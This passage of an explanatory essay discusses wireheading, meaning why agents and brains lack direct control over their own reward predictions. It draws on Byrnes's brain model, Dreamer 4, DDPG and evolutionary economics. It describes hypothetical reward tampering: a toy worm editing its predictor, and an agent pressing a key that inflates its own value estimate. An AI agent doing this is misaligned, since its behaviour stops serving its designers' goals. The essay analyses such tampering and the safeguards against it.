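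Suppose that training adjusted both parts to raise the score. The depth would still move towards 2 cm, but every step would also add 0.1 to b, and this would keep raising the score after the digging had stopped improving. After a thousand steps b would be 105, and the worm would be digging no better than if b had stayed at 5. This is the toy model with an edit of 0.1 per step and no ground truth. If the critic also kept learning from its prediction errors, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the truth available at every step, b would settle at 6. A real critic has many thousands of parameters in place of b, and this kind of training would probably raise some of its estimates more than others, which is more harmful than raising them all equally.

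Byrnes imagines something close to this in the "Wishful thinking" section of *Reward Is Not Enough*. A deity redesigns the human brain so that a single learning rule can adjust all of it. Whenever something really bad happens, the rule traces the event back through the whole brain and edits the synapses. The problem is that the rule can change the parts of the brain that predict trouble as easily as the parts that could avoid it.

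### Practising in imagination

Keeping the actor's training from affecting the critic is harder when the two share most of a network, as they do in Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Dreamer 4 learns from recordings of the video game Minecraft to predict what will happen after each mouse movement and key press, then practises inside its own predictions. It learned to obtain diamonds this way, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, without practising in the real game.

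Dreamer 4's actor and critic are small networks, called the policy head and the value head, attached to the large network that predicts the game. If training the policy head also changed the large network, it could change the value head's input and so raise the value estimates without changing the value head itself. Hafner and colleagues keep the large network frozen at this stage and update only the heads. They report that training the whole network works slightly better but takes more computing power and requires continued training on the original tasks to preserve those abilities. *DreamFormer* (2026), which describes a related system for controlling robots, explicitly says that it keeps its world model fixed to stop the agent's training from altering what the model has learned.

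The value head in Dreamer 4 learns to predict a mixture of imagined rewards and its own later estimates. The policy head learns from whether an imagined action turned out better or worse than the value head had estimated, but not from how much better or worse. Under that rule, the worm's edit, with its error of 85, would count no more than the smell of food, with its error of 4. The edit would take over the worm's behavior more slowly, but it would still count as a success, so the rule wouldn't prevent the problem.

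Other versions of Dreamer do use the size of the difference. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) multiplies it into the actor's training objective, but inside a "stop-gradient", which treats the result as a fixed number. Without the stop-gradient, training could improve the actor's objective by changing the critic's estimates instead of the agent's actions. This protection is a few characters of code, and someone who omitted it might at first notice only that training had become unreliable.

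### What separate training doesn't prevent

An actor that can't change its critic can still exploit the critic's mistakes. If DDPG's critic overrates an unusual way of swinging a leg, training moves the actor towards it, just as it would if the estimate were correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a comparison of such methods, lists overestimated values among DDPG's weaknesses. Exploiting an overestimate corresponds to feeding the predictor a misleading input. The usual remedy is for the agent to try the action and get less reward than predicted, so that further training lowers the estimate.

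A critic can also go wrong without any influence from the actor, because its targets depend partly on its own output. Lillicrap and colleagues found that this made the critic prone to diverge, meaning that its estimates could move further and further from any sensible value. They addressed this with the lagging copies in the formula for y. In OpenAI's version, the copies by default move only 0.5% of the way towards the current networks at each update. This slows the feedback and makes learning much more stable, but it doesn't add any ground truth.

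Versions of Dreamer differ in how much ground truth the critic gets. *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which uses the same actor-critic method as the earlier DreamerV3, trains the critic on both recordings of real experience and imagined sequences, but trains the actor only on imagined ones. In the last phase of Dreamer 4's training, the actor and critic both learn from imagined sequences, with rewards from a learned reward model. If that model is wrong about some situation, nothing in this phase corrects it. The training penalizes the actor for straying far from the behavior it learned from the recordings, which probably limits how badly it can exploit such an error.

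Training the worm's planner and predictor completely separately would not have prevented its original accident. The worm would still have learned to edit its predictor, because the edit was one of its available actions. Dreamer 4 can move a mouse and press keys, and most of DDPG's simulated bodies can only apply forces to their joints, so neither has an action that can change its own critic. Suppose one of Dreamer 4's keys also set the value head's next output to 100. Pressing it would turn out better than the value head had estimated, so the policy head would learn to press it, even though the policy head's training never changed the value head's parameters.

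## How could a brain train its predictors without letting thought rewrite them?

A programmer can freeze one network while another learns, but the parts of a brain are densely connected and learn at the same time. Byrnes has a detailed hypothesis about how the predictors could still stay accurate. He presents it as his own view, not as consensus neuroscience, and in 2024 he revised much of the anatomy, saying he had been confused about it two years earlier. An essay in Asterisk calls his work a remarkable synthesis of the literature, but this isn't a neutral verdict, because its writer had already proposed that evolution gave different parts of the cortex different training signals.

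### The part that learns and the part that doesn't

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are random early in life and become useful through experience. Genes instead wire the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, to do particular jobs, such as producing goosebumps in the cold or making energy-rich food rewarding.

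The planner and the predictors both belong to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes calls the predictors Thought Assessors because they assess whatever thought the planner has just produced. Their ground truth comes from the Steering Subsystem, which computes the rewards but doesn't learn to increase them, so thinking can't train it to give larger ones.

The Steering Subsystem also has its own access to the senses. Signals from the eyes go both to the visual cortex, which learns, and to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which can make a mouse run when an expanding dark blob overhead might be a bird. Byrnes argues that the genome couldn't have attached this reaction to the visual cortex, because genes don't determine which cortical neurons will come to represent such a blob. The double processing, which David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind* treats as an example of clumsy design, helps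 an animal that might fool itself, because the brainstem can register sugar or an injury without relying on what the planner believes.

The brainstem has no concept of debt, soy sauce or next Tuesday, so it depends on the Thought Assessors for information about such things. Byrnes thinks there are dozens to hundreds of small ones, each predicting something the innate circuits can use, such as a salty taste or a release of stress hormone. A much larger one guesses the valence. The innate circuits combine these predictions with information about the body, such as hunger and pain, and send back the actual valence, which determines whether the thought survives. The model therefore has two valence signals, the learned guess and the actual valence, which may differ.

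### When the guess becomes its own target

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* introduces the circuit using digestion as an example. A predictor estimates how much digestive enzyme the body will need. Most of the time, an innate circuit passes this estimate on as the instruction to make enzymes, and a copy of that instruction returns to the predictor as the value it should have predicted. Byrnes calls this "defer-to-predictor mode." In "override mode," the innate circuit sends its own signal instead, either because food is arriving and there aren't enough enzymes, or because enzyme production has gone on for a long time and the animal still hasn't eaten.

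As long as the animal's situation and thoughts stay the same, only the overrides train the predictor. If they mostly push enzyme production up, the predictor's guess rises until upward and downward overrides balance.

Byrnes thinks valence works the same way. While a person climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater, nothing overrides the guess, so if the guess for "I'm getting my sweater" is 4, the actual valence is also 4 and the person keeps climbing. If innate circuits then respond to the sweater's warmth with an actual valence of 8, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the guess to 4.4.

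The person has walked through several rooms by then, but Byrnes argues that the most important part of the input has stayed the same, because the idea of getting the sweater has been in mind the whole time. The pleasure can therefore train that idea in one step, instead of training earlier and earlier moments of the trip a fraction of a second at a time.

Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain how David Burns lost his fear on the ladder. In this explanation, Burns learned in the seconds after the override had calmed him, while he was still at the top. If someone had taken Burns off the ladder as soon as the fear stopped, Byrnes would be less confident in the cure, although he thinks replaying the memory later could have some of the same effect.

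The ladder story has other possible explanations. For example, Burns might have calmed down because of a new thought, that he wasn't falling, without needing an innate circuit. One man's memory of high school isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Can optimism sustain itself?

Suppose the predictor's guess for a plan is 12 when it should be 6. In defer-to-predictor mode the target is also 12, so the mistake produces no error signal and the plan stays attractive. Such mistakes will be common even if the planner can't edit anything, because a planner that keeps whichever ideas score well will tend to keep overrated ones, much as DQN did.

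If the copy is exact, as it is in Byrnes's simplified circuit, the target equals the guess, so the guess doesn't climb. If the copy were 2% too strong, the target for a guess of 12 would be 12.24. With a learning rate of 0.1, the guess would grow by 0.2% per step and double in about 350 steps. If the copy were 2% too weak, the guess would halve in about the same time. Neurons probably don't make perfect copies, so a slightly weak copy would be safer, though it would also let some well-founded hopes fade.

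Bad news usually ends a false hope. The person gets upstairs and finds the drawer empty. They can't sincerely keep thinking "I'm getting my sweater" while looking into the empty drawer, and the predictor's guess for the thought that replaces it is lower. When thoughts change without an override, the circuit uses the new guess as the target for the old one, so the old guess falls.

Some hopes are never tested. A person can enjoy the plan of writing a novel for twenty years without writing any of it. If the innate circuits put a time limit on unfulfilled hope, as Byrnes suggests they do on digestive enzymes and fear, the plan would eventually lose its appeal. Such people exist, which suggests that any such limit is loose.

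Learning from the next guess also seems to let people change their predictors just by thinking. Suppose the idea of doing a tax return scores −2 and the idea of lying on a beach scores 8. Someone thinks of the tax return and then of the beach. The circuit takes 8 as the target, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the tax return rises from −2 to −1. Two more repetitions raise it to −0.1 and then to about 0.7, so three short daydreams have made the tax return attractive. Nobody can make themselves like doing taxes that easily. Byrnes justifies this kind of learning by saying that the newer guess reflects something the animal has just found out, which is true of the empty drawer but not of the beach. Unlike the simplified circuit, real brains either learn much more slowly from a mere change of subject or can somehow distinguish it from new information.

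### What gets the credit

After a pleasant surprise, a process called credit assignment determines what will seem better in future. Byrnes's rule is roughly that the thought active when the ground truth arrives gets the credit.

To see how this works, suppose that every concept has a weight and that the guess for a thought is the sum of the weights of the concepts in it. After the ground truth arrives, each of those weights changes by

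α × (ground truth − guess)

where α is the learning rate. A person wins a prize worth 10 while thinking about their own skill, with a weight of 2, and their lucky underwear, with a weight of 0. The guess was 2, so the error is 8. With α = 0.1, both weights go up by 0.8, and the underwear now has some appeal of its own. The weakness of the other competitors may have been the real reason for the win, but it gets nothing if the person wasn't thinking about it.

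If skill had already had a weight of 10, the error would have been zero and the underwear's weight would not have increased. Byrnes says credit assignment is "finders keepers" because the first good predictor removes the error that later ones need to learn. He thinks this is related to what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already expects an event learns little about additional signals for it.

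The formula has no term for the person's wishes. Deciding that skill deserves all the credit is another thought, with its own score. Likewise, if someone thinks "this tax return is worth 100," the predictor receives a thought about a number and scores it by what has followed such thoughts before. Byrnes's main answer is that thoughts drive the predictors as their input, but the corrections that change the predictors' weights come from the innate circuits.

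Such a simple procedure makes mistakes. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has described feeling butterflies in her stomach on a date and taking them for love, when she was coming down with the flu. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, another of Byrnes's essays, retells a story about Anthony Dickinson, who studies learning in animals. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, then drank too much wine and threw up that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, but he began to feel sick when he was close enough to see it and gagged when he put some in his mouth.

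Dickinson wasn't eating watermelon when he threw up, so the simple rule needs amending. Taste neurons seem to enter a special state for several hours after they fire, and Byrnes suggests that the brain can still link neurons in this state to later nausea. Several hours is long enough for bad food to make someone sick. The brain also limits which cues it links to which outcomes. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to link a taste with a shock or a sound with nausea.

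Timing matters at shorter intervals too. If someone is thinking about a television program and gets punched in the back, their attention has to switch to the punch before the learning happens, or the brain will attribute the pain to the program. Byrnes believes brains mostly get this order right.

The planner still has some indirect influence over the predictors, because it partly determines which thought is active when something good happens. Byrnes expects that a person who hates something could, with enough skill and planning, teach themselves to like it. He thinks they would do this by having the right thoughts at the right times, which is much harder than setting a predictor's output directly.

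### Knowing and wanting

Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident it would give him very intense feelings, and he has read neuroscience papers on how it works, but he finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral. Reading changed his beliefs but supplied no ground truth, so the formula's weight for cocaine stayed near 0. If he took some and the ground truth was 50, the weight would jump to 5 after one dose. This would explain why people get addicted to cocaine by using it and not by reading about it.

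The model can also accommodate the fact that people act on what they hear. They go to restaurants that friends recommend, and many try a drug for the first time because of what others have told them. "A delicious meal" already has a high weight from earlier meals, and the recommendation makes it part of the thought of going to the restaurant. A description of cocaine could tempt someone in the same way if it brought to mind a feeling they already valued. So reading can affect motivation by changing what a thought contains, but it doesn't train the predictor on the reward from the drug itself.

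Imagination works under a similar restriction. According to Byrnes, valence reaches the planner both as a control signal, which keeps or discards the current thought, and as a sensation, which the planner learns to predict as it does sights and sounds. People can therefore imagine how pleased they would be to win a race, just as they can imagine a purple tree outside the window, without producing either the pleasure or the tree. Someone who says "I'd be so incredibly angry" may flush a little and have a slightly faster heartbeat, but their body isn't in a state of incredible anger.

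An agent built like this can think about a valence of 100 while its real valence is 2. The imagined feeling can still raise the real valence somewhat, because it is part of the thought that the predictors are scoring. If it raised the real valence all the way to the imagined one, people could set their valence by picturing it, which would amount to voluntary control. Experience probably keeps the effect small, as it would for a worm that imagined the smell of food.

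Brains may not treat valence as a sensation. People might instead work out how they feel about an idea by noticing whether they keep coming back to it. Even then, imagining a feeling would be different from having it.

### Why nobody should learn not to see lions

The empty drawer corrects a false hope only if the person sees that it's empty. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains how learning from reward could distort perception. Someone who visits Lion Country and gets mauled should become less inclined to plan such trips. But recognizing a lion is also unpleasant, even if the person gets away. If the visual cortex learned from reward the way planning does, it would learn not to recognize lions, and then a lion would eat the person.

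In *Reward Is Not Enough*, a camper called Ned has the deity's redesigned brain. He hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The new learning rule makes camping in the outback less appealing to him, as intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognize a moving black shape as a spider.

Byrnes thinks brains avoid this because basic sensory processing learns by predicting the next sensory input. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he says that reinforcement learning is for making decisions, and this part of the brain isn't supposed to make any. A visual cortex that missed the lion would be bad at predicting the next few moments, so learning from prediction errors discourages the mistake that learning from reward would encourage. He believes some higher sensory areas do learn from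 reward, but from a separate reward for attending to important things, whether good or bad, so they would be rewarded for spotting the lion.

The lion example illustrates what a brain would need, and songbirds provide some biological evidence about what brains have. A bird that sings badly needs to practise more, but if bad singing made practice unrewarding, the bird would give up. Citing a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg, Byrnes says that evolution solved this by using different signals for different parts of the brain. The part that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides how to spend the day can get more reward for practice when the song is bad. This supports the idea that one brain can use several training signals, but it isn't evidence about valence specifically.

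### How wishes get in anyway

Looking is partly a decision, so reward can influence it. In Alexander's example, someone notices a yellowish blob out of the corner of their eye. Turning to look is sensible, but it might lead to the unpleasant discovery of a lion. Most people would turn, but many of them would put off opening their budgeting program if they suspected they were behind on their taxes.

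Alexander speculates that because taxes are so new in evolutionary terms, the brain handles them partly with circuits that reward can train. If it used only such circuits, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax authorities would convince them otherwise. If only 5% of the circuits were of this kind, people might just learn not to check. He suggests that motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what is comfortable, comes from forming beliefs with a similar mix of circuits.

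Byrnes can explain biased beliefs without mixed circuits. People can learn purely from evidence and still end up with biased beliefs, because they choose what to read, whom to talk to and what to pay attention to. People stop expecting to find cash in an empty wallet once they look inside, but someone who would like to believe that socialists are violent can spend their time reading about the violent ones.

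Valence also affects how long people search for an answer. A person wondering how to open a coconut has an attractive goal. If the goal is worth 5 and the effort of thinking subtracts 1, the thought scores 4 and the person keeps thinking. An engineer wondering how her own design could fail is considering an unpleasant outcome. If that outcome is worth −5, the same effort lowers the score to −6 and she soon thinks about something else. Byrnes suggests that this is why organizations assign the job of finding flaws to a separate team, whose members want to find them.

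If people are biased only because they choose their evidence, most of the bias should disappear when everyone takes in the same evidence, but some should remain if reward trains the beliefs themselves. This would be hard to test, because two people can read the same page while one of them dwells on its weakest sentence. Both explanations could be partly right. Byrnes thinks there is probably also some truth in the theory that evolution favored self-serving beliefs because sincere people are more persuasive.

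Byrnes's account fits the fact that people rarely fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. If they're wrong, they get wet, whereas a mistaken political opinion may never affect the person who holds it. The account has more trouble explaining worry. A parent whose child is out after curfew may think of one disaster after another, though by this account all of those thoughts should have negative valence and be dropped. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, a separate mechanism that forces the parent's thoughts back to the anxiety, as happens with an itch. That is plausible, but the more such mechanisms the theory has, the harder it is to find an observation that would count against it.

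### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes gives an example of an override from an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. The rats had grown up well fed and had never been short of salt. In the test cage, a small stick sometimes came out of the wall with a sound. Eight seconds later the stick withdrew, and a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats quickly came to dislike the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

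The researchers then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce the feeling of severe salt deprivation. The rats' behavior reversed almost at once. When the stick came out, this time without salt water, they went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed at it.

They had never tasted strong salt while needing it, so they couldn't have learned that the stick might lead to something good. Byrnes proposes that the valence predictor still gave a bad score, perhaps −8, while one of the small predictors signaled that salt was coming, as it had before. But the innate circuits now responded differently to that signal. Because the body was apparently in severe need of salt, they overrode the −8 with a strongly positive score, without first retraining any predictor.

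If this is right, the actual valence can differ from the learned guess, even when the guess is based on plenty of experience. That supports the model's claim that innate circuits have final control over valence. It is weaker evidence about voluntary control, because the researchers changed the rats' bodily state and didn't test whether a rat could make the stick attractive just by thinking.

Byrnes also considers an explanation without an override. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and some of their food must have tasted slightly salty. Their valence predictors might have learned from this that salt is good when the body needs it, and applied that rule to the stick. He doesn't favor this explanation but thinks it's worth checking.

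Alternatively, the rats may have planned their approach to the stick, expecting salt and working out that it would now be good. Byrnes objects that a planner that knows about rewards only from past experience couldn't have known what salt would be worth in a state it had never been in. But the objection wouldn't apply to a planner that could try out an imagined taste on the innate circuits, and such a planner would be hard to tell apart from Byrnes's model by behavior alone.

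A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague is some evidence against planning. In simplified form, the rats were in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the others, the doors were swapped. The researchers then made all the rats feel short of salt and tested them with the lever disconnected and the doors shut. If the rats were planning to get salt, those whose lever had opened the salt-water door should have pressed more. Both groups pressed equally often, though the salt deprivation did affect how much they pressed. Byrnes thinks being in the cage was enough to trigger the prediction of salt, which made whatever the rats thought of doing seem like a good idea, and the lever was an obvious thing to try.

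Rats don't always adjust so quickly. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Unlike the rats in the salt experiment, these rats apparently had to learn from experience what a drink was worth when they were thirsty.

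Byrnes suggests that the small predictors respond mainly to what is about to happen. The stick came just before the salt, but a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the drink and open a flap. This fits well with one of Balleine's results, in which rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry often kept pressing it when they were full, but didn't then open the flap to the food. The difference between salt and sugar water could also matter. In 2026, Byrnes added a note saying that he had oversimplified the point about timing, at least for humans.

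An explanation that can account for both the rats that adjusted and the rats that didn't is hard to refute with more experiments of the same kind. Byrnes doesn't rank such experiments high as a way of learning about the brain. He prefers studies that trace which neurons connect to which, or that stimulate or destroy particular neurons and record what the animal does. These studies would also be a more direct way to look for a connection that lets the planner set valence regardless of what it is thinking.

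## Is preventing wireheading the reason evolution withheld this control?

Tracing connections in the brain might show that the planner can't set valence directly, but it wouldn't show why. The anti-wireheading explanation is that animals with this control would have raised their own reward predictions, neglected food and mates, and left fewer offspring. Whether that is right depends on how evolution shapes rewards and what else could explain the missing control.

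### Inherited rewards and learned values

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward function as something an animal inherits and the value function as something it learns during its life. For a given kind of learner, they define the optimal reward function as the one that gives the highest expected fitness:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is the learner's whole life history, F(h) is the fitness that results from it, and E is the average over the environments it might live in. The definition doesn't require the reward to resemble fitness.

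In one of their experiments, simulated agents lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness each time it ate. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The food and water changed corners from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn where to go. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and one that rewarded only eating did very poorly. The best function gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 to one that was only hungry, and 0.5 or 1 to one that had just eaten.

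The penalty for being thirsty while hungry was therefore 0.04. Only functions with penalties fairly close to that did better than the best function that ignored thirst. Some of the other functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents didn't eat often enough. An agent that could add 0.04 to its reward whenever it was thirsty would have cancelled the penalty. Since 0.04 is tiny next to the reward for eating, even a little voluntary control can do damage if the agent uses it in the wrong place.

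Full control would make the inherited reward function irrelevant. Suppose a learner replaced every reward with a 1. Its life history would then be the same whichever reward function it had inherited, so E[F(h)] would be the same for all of them. A mutation that made water more rewarding couldn't help or harm it, so selection couldn't favor one reward function over another. Editing the predictor has the same effect, because in these agents an inherited reward influences behavior only by training the predictor.

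Selection could still act on the control itself. Suppose that 1% of a population lacks it, goes on foraging, and leaves 10% more offspring per generation than the rest. After about 50 generations, half the population lacks it. This is the best theoretical support for the explanatory claim, but it doesn't show that animals with the control ever existed. The experiments by Singh and colleagues don't show this either. Their agents had no way to alter their rewards or values directly, so the experiments started with the lack of control that the claim is supposed to explain.

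### A gauge with a limited range

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005; final version 2007), the economists Rayo and Becker model happiness as a tool for comparing options. They compare evolution to an employer who designs a bonus scheme. The employee, for example a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit, knows the local conditions and chooses what to do. The scheme determines how happy each possible haul makes her.

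Two limits make the design difficult. Happiness has a minimum and a maximum, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1, and the forager can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness is too similar. They prove that the best scheme gives a happiness of 1 for any haul that reaches a benchmark and 0 for anything less. If the forager's perception is nearly perfect, the benchmark should be close to the average haul from the best available choice. It should also change with conditions, because her happiness can't help her compare options if she always reaches the benchmark or never does.

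Suppose she can notice only differences in expected happiness of more than 0.04. One valley gives her a 60% chance of reaching the benchmark and another 55%, so her expected happiness is 0.60 in the first and 0.55 in the second, and she picks the first. If she can add 0.3 to her happiness, up to the maximum of 1, success still feels like 1, but failure now feels like 0.3. The expected values become 0.72 and 0.685, a difference of 0.035, and she can no longer tell which valley is better. So even a boost that preserves the order of preference can do harm when the scale has a ceiling and the agent can't notice small differences.

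Rayo and Becker also consider a less direct way to cheat. If the benchmark depends on past hauls, a forager could slack off today to make tomorrow's benchmark easier to reach. They show that this pays only if

Σ δˢβₛ > 1

where βₛ is the weight that the benchmark gives to the haul s periods ago and δ is how much the forager discounts happiness one period later. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a δ of 0.9, the sum is 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86, so slacking doesn't pay. It never pays if the benchmark is an ordinary average of past hauls and the forager discounts the future at all. Alternatively, the benchmark could be her own estimate of what full effort would bring, which slacking doesn't lower. That leaves her another way to cheat, which is to believe that conditions are worse than they are. In this model, then, an animal can safely have some influence over its own happiness if abusing it costs more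 than it gains.

### Why pain isn't just a warning

Marginal Revolution's *Pain as an agency problem* (2011) quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins asking why pain has to be so painful, when a brain could respond to an injury by raising "a little red flag" that means "don't do that again." He tentatively suggests that the brain might act against the interests of its genes, perhaps for pleasure, unless something as bad as agony prevented it.

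Suppose a hunter has sprained her ankle. Hunting is worth 6 to her and the pain counts for −8, so the total is −2 and she rests. If her children are starving and hunting is worth 12, the total is 4 and she goes hunting despite the pain. It is useful that other motives can outweigh the pain. But if she could set the −8 to 0, she would hunt in both cases and the ankle might never heal. Dawkins's argument therefore supports denying the planner control over how much a warning counts. It doesn't fully explain why the warning should hurt, because a painless flag with a fixed score of −8 would keep her at home just as well.

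Some people feel little or no pain, which can be fatal, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Is there an evolutionary advantage to feeling pain?* (2021). This shows how useful pain is, but these people can't control it voluntarily. Someone who could switch pain on and off might switch it off only during dental work.

Even a sensible person might misuse the switch, though. In a review of pain from the standpoint of evolutionary medicine, Nesse and Schulkin argue that much pain that seems excessive is normal because too little pain often does far more harm than too much, which they call the smoke detector principle. If ignoring a real injury does 100 times as much harm as resting, it is worth resting when the chance of injury is only 2%, even though 49 of every 50 alarms will be false. A person with an off switch could learn from experience that the pain is nearly always a false alarm,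 and turn it off without any wish to feel better than the facts justify. That wouldn't be wireheading, but evolution would have reason to prevent it too.

### The case for a little optimism

So far, control over one's own predictions has looked harmful or useless. The best argument that some inflation is beneficial comes from economics. Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), start from the idea that people enjoy looking forward to things. An optimist is therefore happier today, but also makes worse decisions, because she acts on the same beliefs that she enjoys. Brunnermeier and Parker call the beliefs that best balance the two "optimal expectations." With two periods and all consumption in the second, and leaving out a constant discount factor, they maximize

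W = ½Ê[u(c)] + ½E[u(c)]

where c is what the person consumes in the second period and u(c) is the utility it brings. The first term, Ê[u(c)], is the utility she expects given her own beliefs, and E[u(c)] is the utility she will get on average in reality. She chooses her actions to maximize the first term, and her beliefs are whatever makes W largest.

A simplified example shows how the balance works. A forager decides how many hours to pick fruit. Each hour really yields 4 units, and tiredness costs her half the square of the hours she works. If she believes the yield is 4, she works for 4 hours and both expects and gets 16 − 8 = 8. If she believes it is 5, she works for 5 hours, expects 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 and gets 20 − 12.5 = 7.5. In the table, looking forward counts for a quarter of her well-being and the actual result for three quarters. (With equal weights, this example would favor unlimited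 optimism. In Brunnermeier and Parker's investment model, the danger of ending up with nothing sets a limit.)

| Yield she believes in, and hours worked | Payoff expected | Payoff received | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the truth) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.2 | 8.82 | 7.98 | 8.19 |
| 4.4 | 9.68 | 7.92 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 8 |

A belief of 4.2 raises what she expects by 0.82 and lowers what she gets by only 0.02. A belief of 4.4 roughly doubles the gain, to 1.68, but quadruples the loss, to 0.08. Economists call this a first-order gain and a second-order loss. Near the truth, the loss is so small that some optimism always improves well-being, and here the best belief is 6.

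Natural selection doesn't maximize well-being, however. If the forager's fitness depends only on the payoff she receives, her best belief is the true one, 4. Brunnermeier and Parker likewise say that accurate beliefs are best in their model when only real outcomes count. But selection against slight optimism would be weak. Believing in 4.2 lowers the forager's payoff by 0.25%, and in a small population chance can easily outweigh a disadvantage of that size.

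Brunnermeier and Parker give three reasons why evolution might not eliminate the optimists in their model. The first is that these optimists are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, because their optimism shrinks when mistakes do more harm. This gives them an advantage over other biased people, but not over accurate ones. The second is that many economic environments reward risk-taking, but an accurate person with a taste for risk could take the same risks. The third, a link between happiness and health, is stronger because it makes anticipation itself count towards fitness. If each point of expected payoff added a tenth of a point to the forager's fitness through better health, her best belief would be about 4.4.

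Fitness can favor a slightly optimistic predictor and still favor an animal that can't set its own optimism. Brunnermeier and Parker describe the process that biases beliefs as "hard-wired and subconscious," and their agents don't know it exists. The process can stop at the best level of optimism only because it responds to real outcomes as well as expected ones. But the forager judges by her beliefs. If she could choose her belief and settled on 8, she would expect a payoff of 32 and see no reason to reconsider until the fruit came in.

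They do suggest a more limited role for choice, in which people can choose how closely to check a prediction but not what answer they reach. People may approach a task optimistically and then decide how hard to think about whether they are right. When mistakes have serious consequences, they think harder and their beliefs become more accurate. Weather forecasters and people who set betting odds, for example, predict very accurately.

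### Could the control be missing for some other reason?

The simplest alternative is that the control never existed, so evolution had nothing to remove. Byrnes makes this kind of argument about motivated reasoning in his reply to the essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?*. Nobody has to explain why humans didn't evolve to fly, because no feasible mutation would give them flight. The missing connection between the planner and valence might need no special explanation for the same reason.

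But a connection between two parts of the brain seems much easier to evolve than wings. People can control several muscles that also work automatically, such as those for blinking and breathing. Both explanations could also be true. The control might have been absent at first because no mutation had produced it, and stayed absent because the few animals that acquired it did badly.

Another possibility is that planning and evaluation are separate because this lets brains react faster or makes them easier to build. A mouse, for example, can run from a dark blob overhead without waiting for its cortex to identify it. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes that general long-range planning is a recent addition to an older, short-sighted system for evaluating plans. If so, the planner may lack direct control over the evaluator simply because the evaluator already worked when evolution added the planner.

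Evolution might also withhold control because the learner knows too little to use it well. The economist John Kay writes that pain is beneficial because evolution is, on balance, better than the sufferer at deciding how to respond to harm. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents could open boxes, but the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function encouraged the agents to open boxes anyway, so they were ready when food appeared. An agent that could revise its own rewards might reasonably have concluded that opening empty boxes was a waste of time. It would then have gone hungry later for lack of practice, even without inflating its rewards.

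The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), gives a social reason for emotions that people can't switch off. Suppose a neighbor steals fruit worth 3 units to the victim, who would lose 5 units in a fight to get it back. A victim who could calm down at will would let the theft go, and a thief who knew this would keep stealing. If the thief can see that the victim can't help getting furious, the thief may leave the fruit alone. Control over anger would therefore harm the victim even if they used it sensibly every time, because others would know that the threat to fight was empty.

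The psychologist Shimon Edelman and his colleagues apply a similar idea inside the brain. In their theory, described in Discover's *Why Does Pain Hurt?*, pain is a burden that makes the choice of action reliable, much as the burden of a peacock's tail guarantees that he is a high-quality mate. One weakness of the comparison is that a peacock gains by deceiving a peahen, whereas the parts of one brain all do well or badly together. Those parts could still work against each other if they learned from different signals, as Byrnes argues the planner and predictors do.

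*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that an agent may not need protection from wireheading. On this view, reward signals are evidence about something else, called basic value, just as signals from the retina are evidence about distance, and the mind isn't trying to maximize the signals themselves. A reward that someone produced for themselves would then be like an optical illusion, which they could discount once they knew its source. If minds work this way, the danger of wireheading can't be why evolution withheld this control.

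That answer requires the agent to know where the reward came from. De Font-Reaulx shows that simple temporal-difference learning can also find basic value, provided that the signals are right on average. Self-made rewards are always too high, so they would mislead a simple learner that couldn't identify them. This makes his argument more plausible for people than for worms. If animals have lacked this control since they were much like worms, his argument doesn't remove the original danger.

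### Holding one's breath

People can control their breathing enough to swim underwater or get through smoke. While they hold their breath, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and causes an increasingly strong urge to breathe, and they nearly always give in to it. If someone holds out until they faint, automatic breathing resumes.

Control over valence could have similar limits, giving people only enough to finish a chore such as a tax return. That would be useful, so if wireheading were the only obstacle, why don't people have it?

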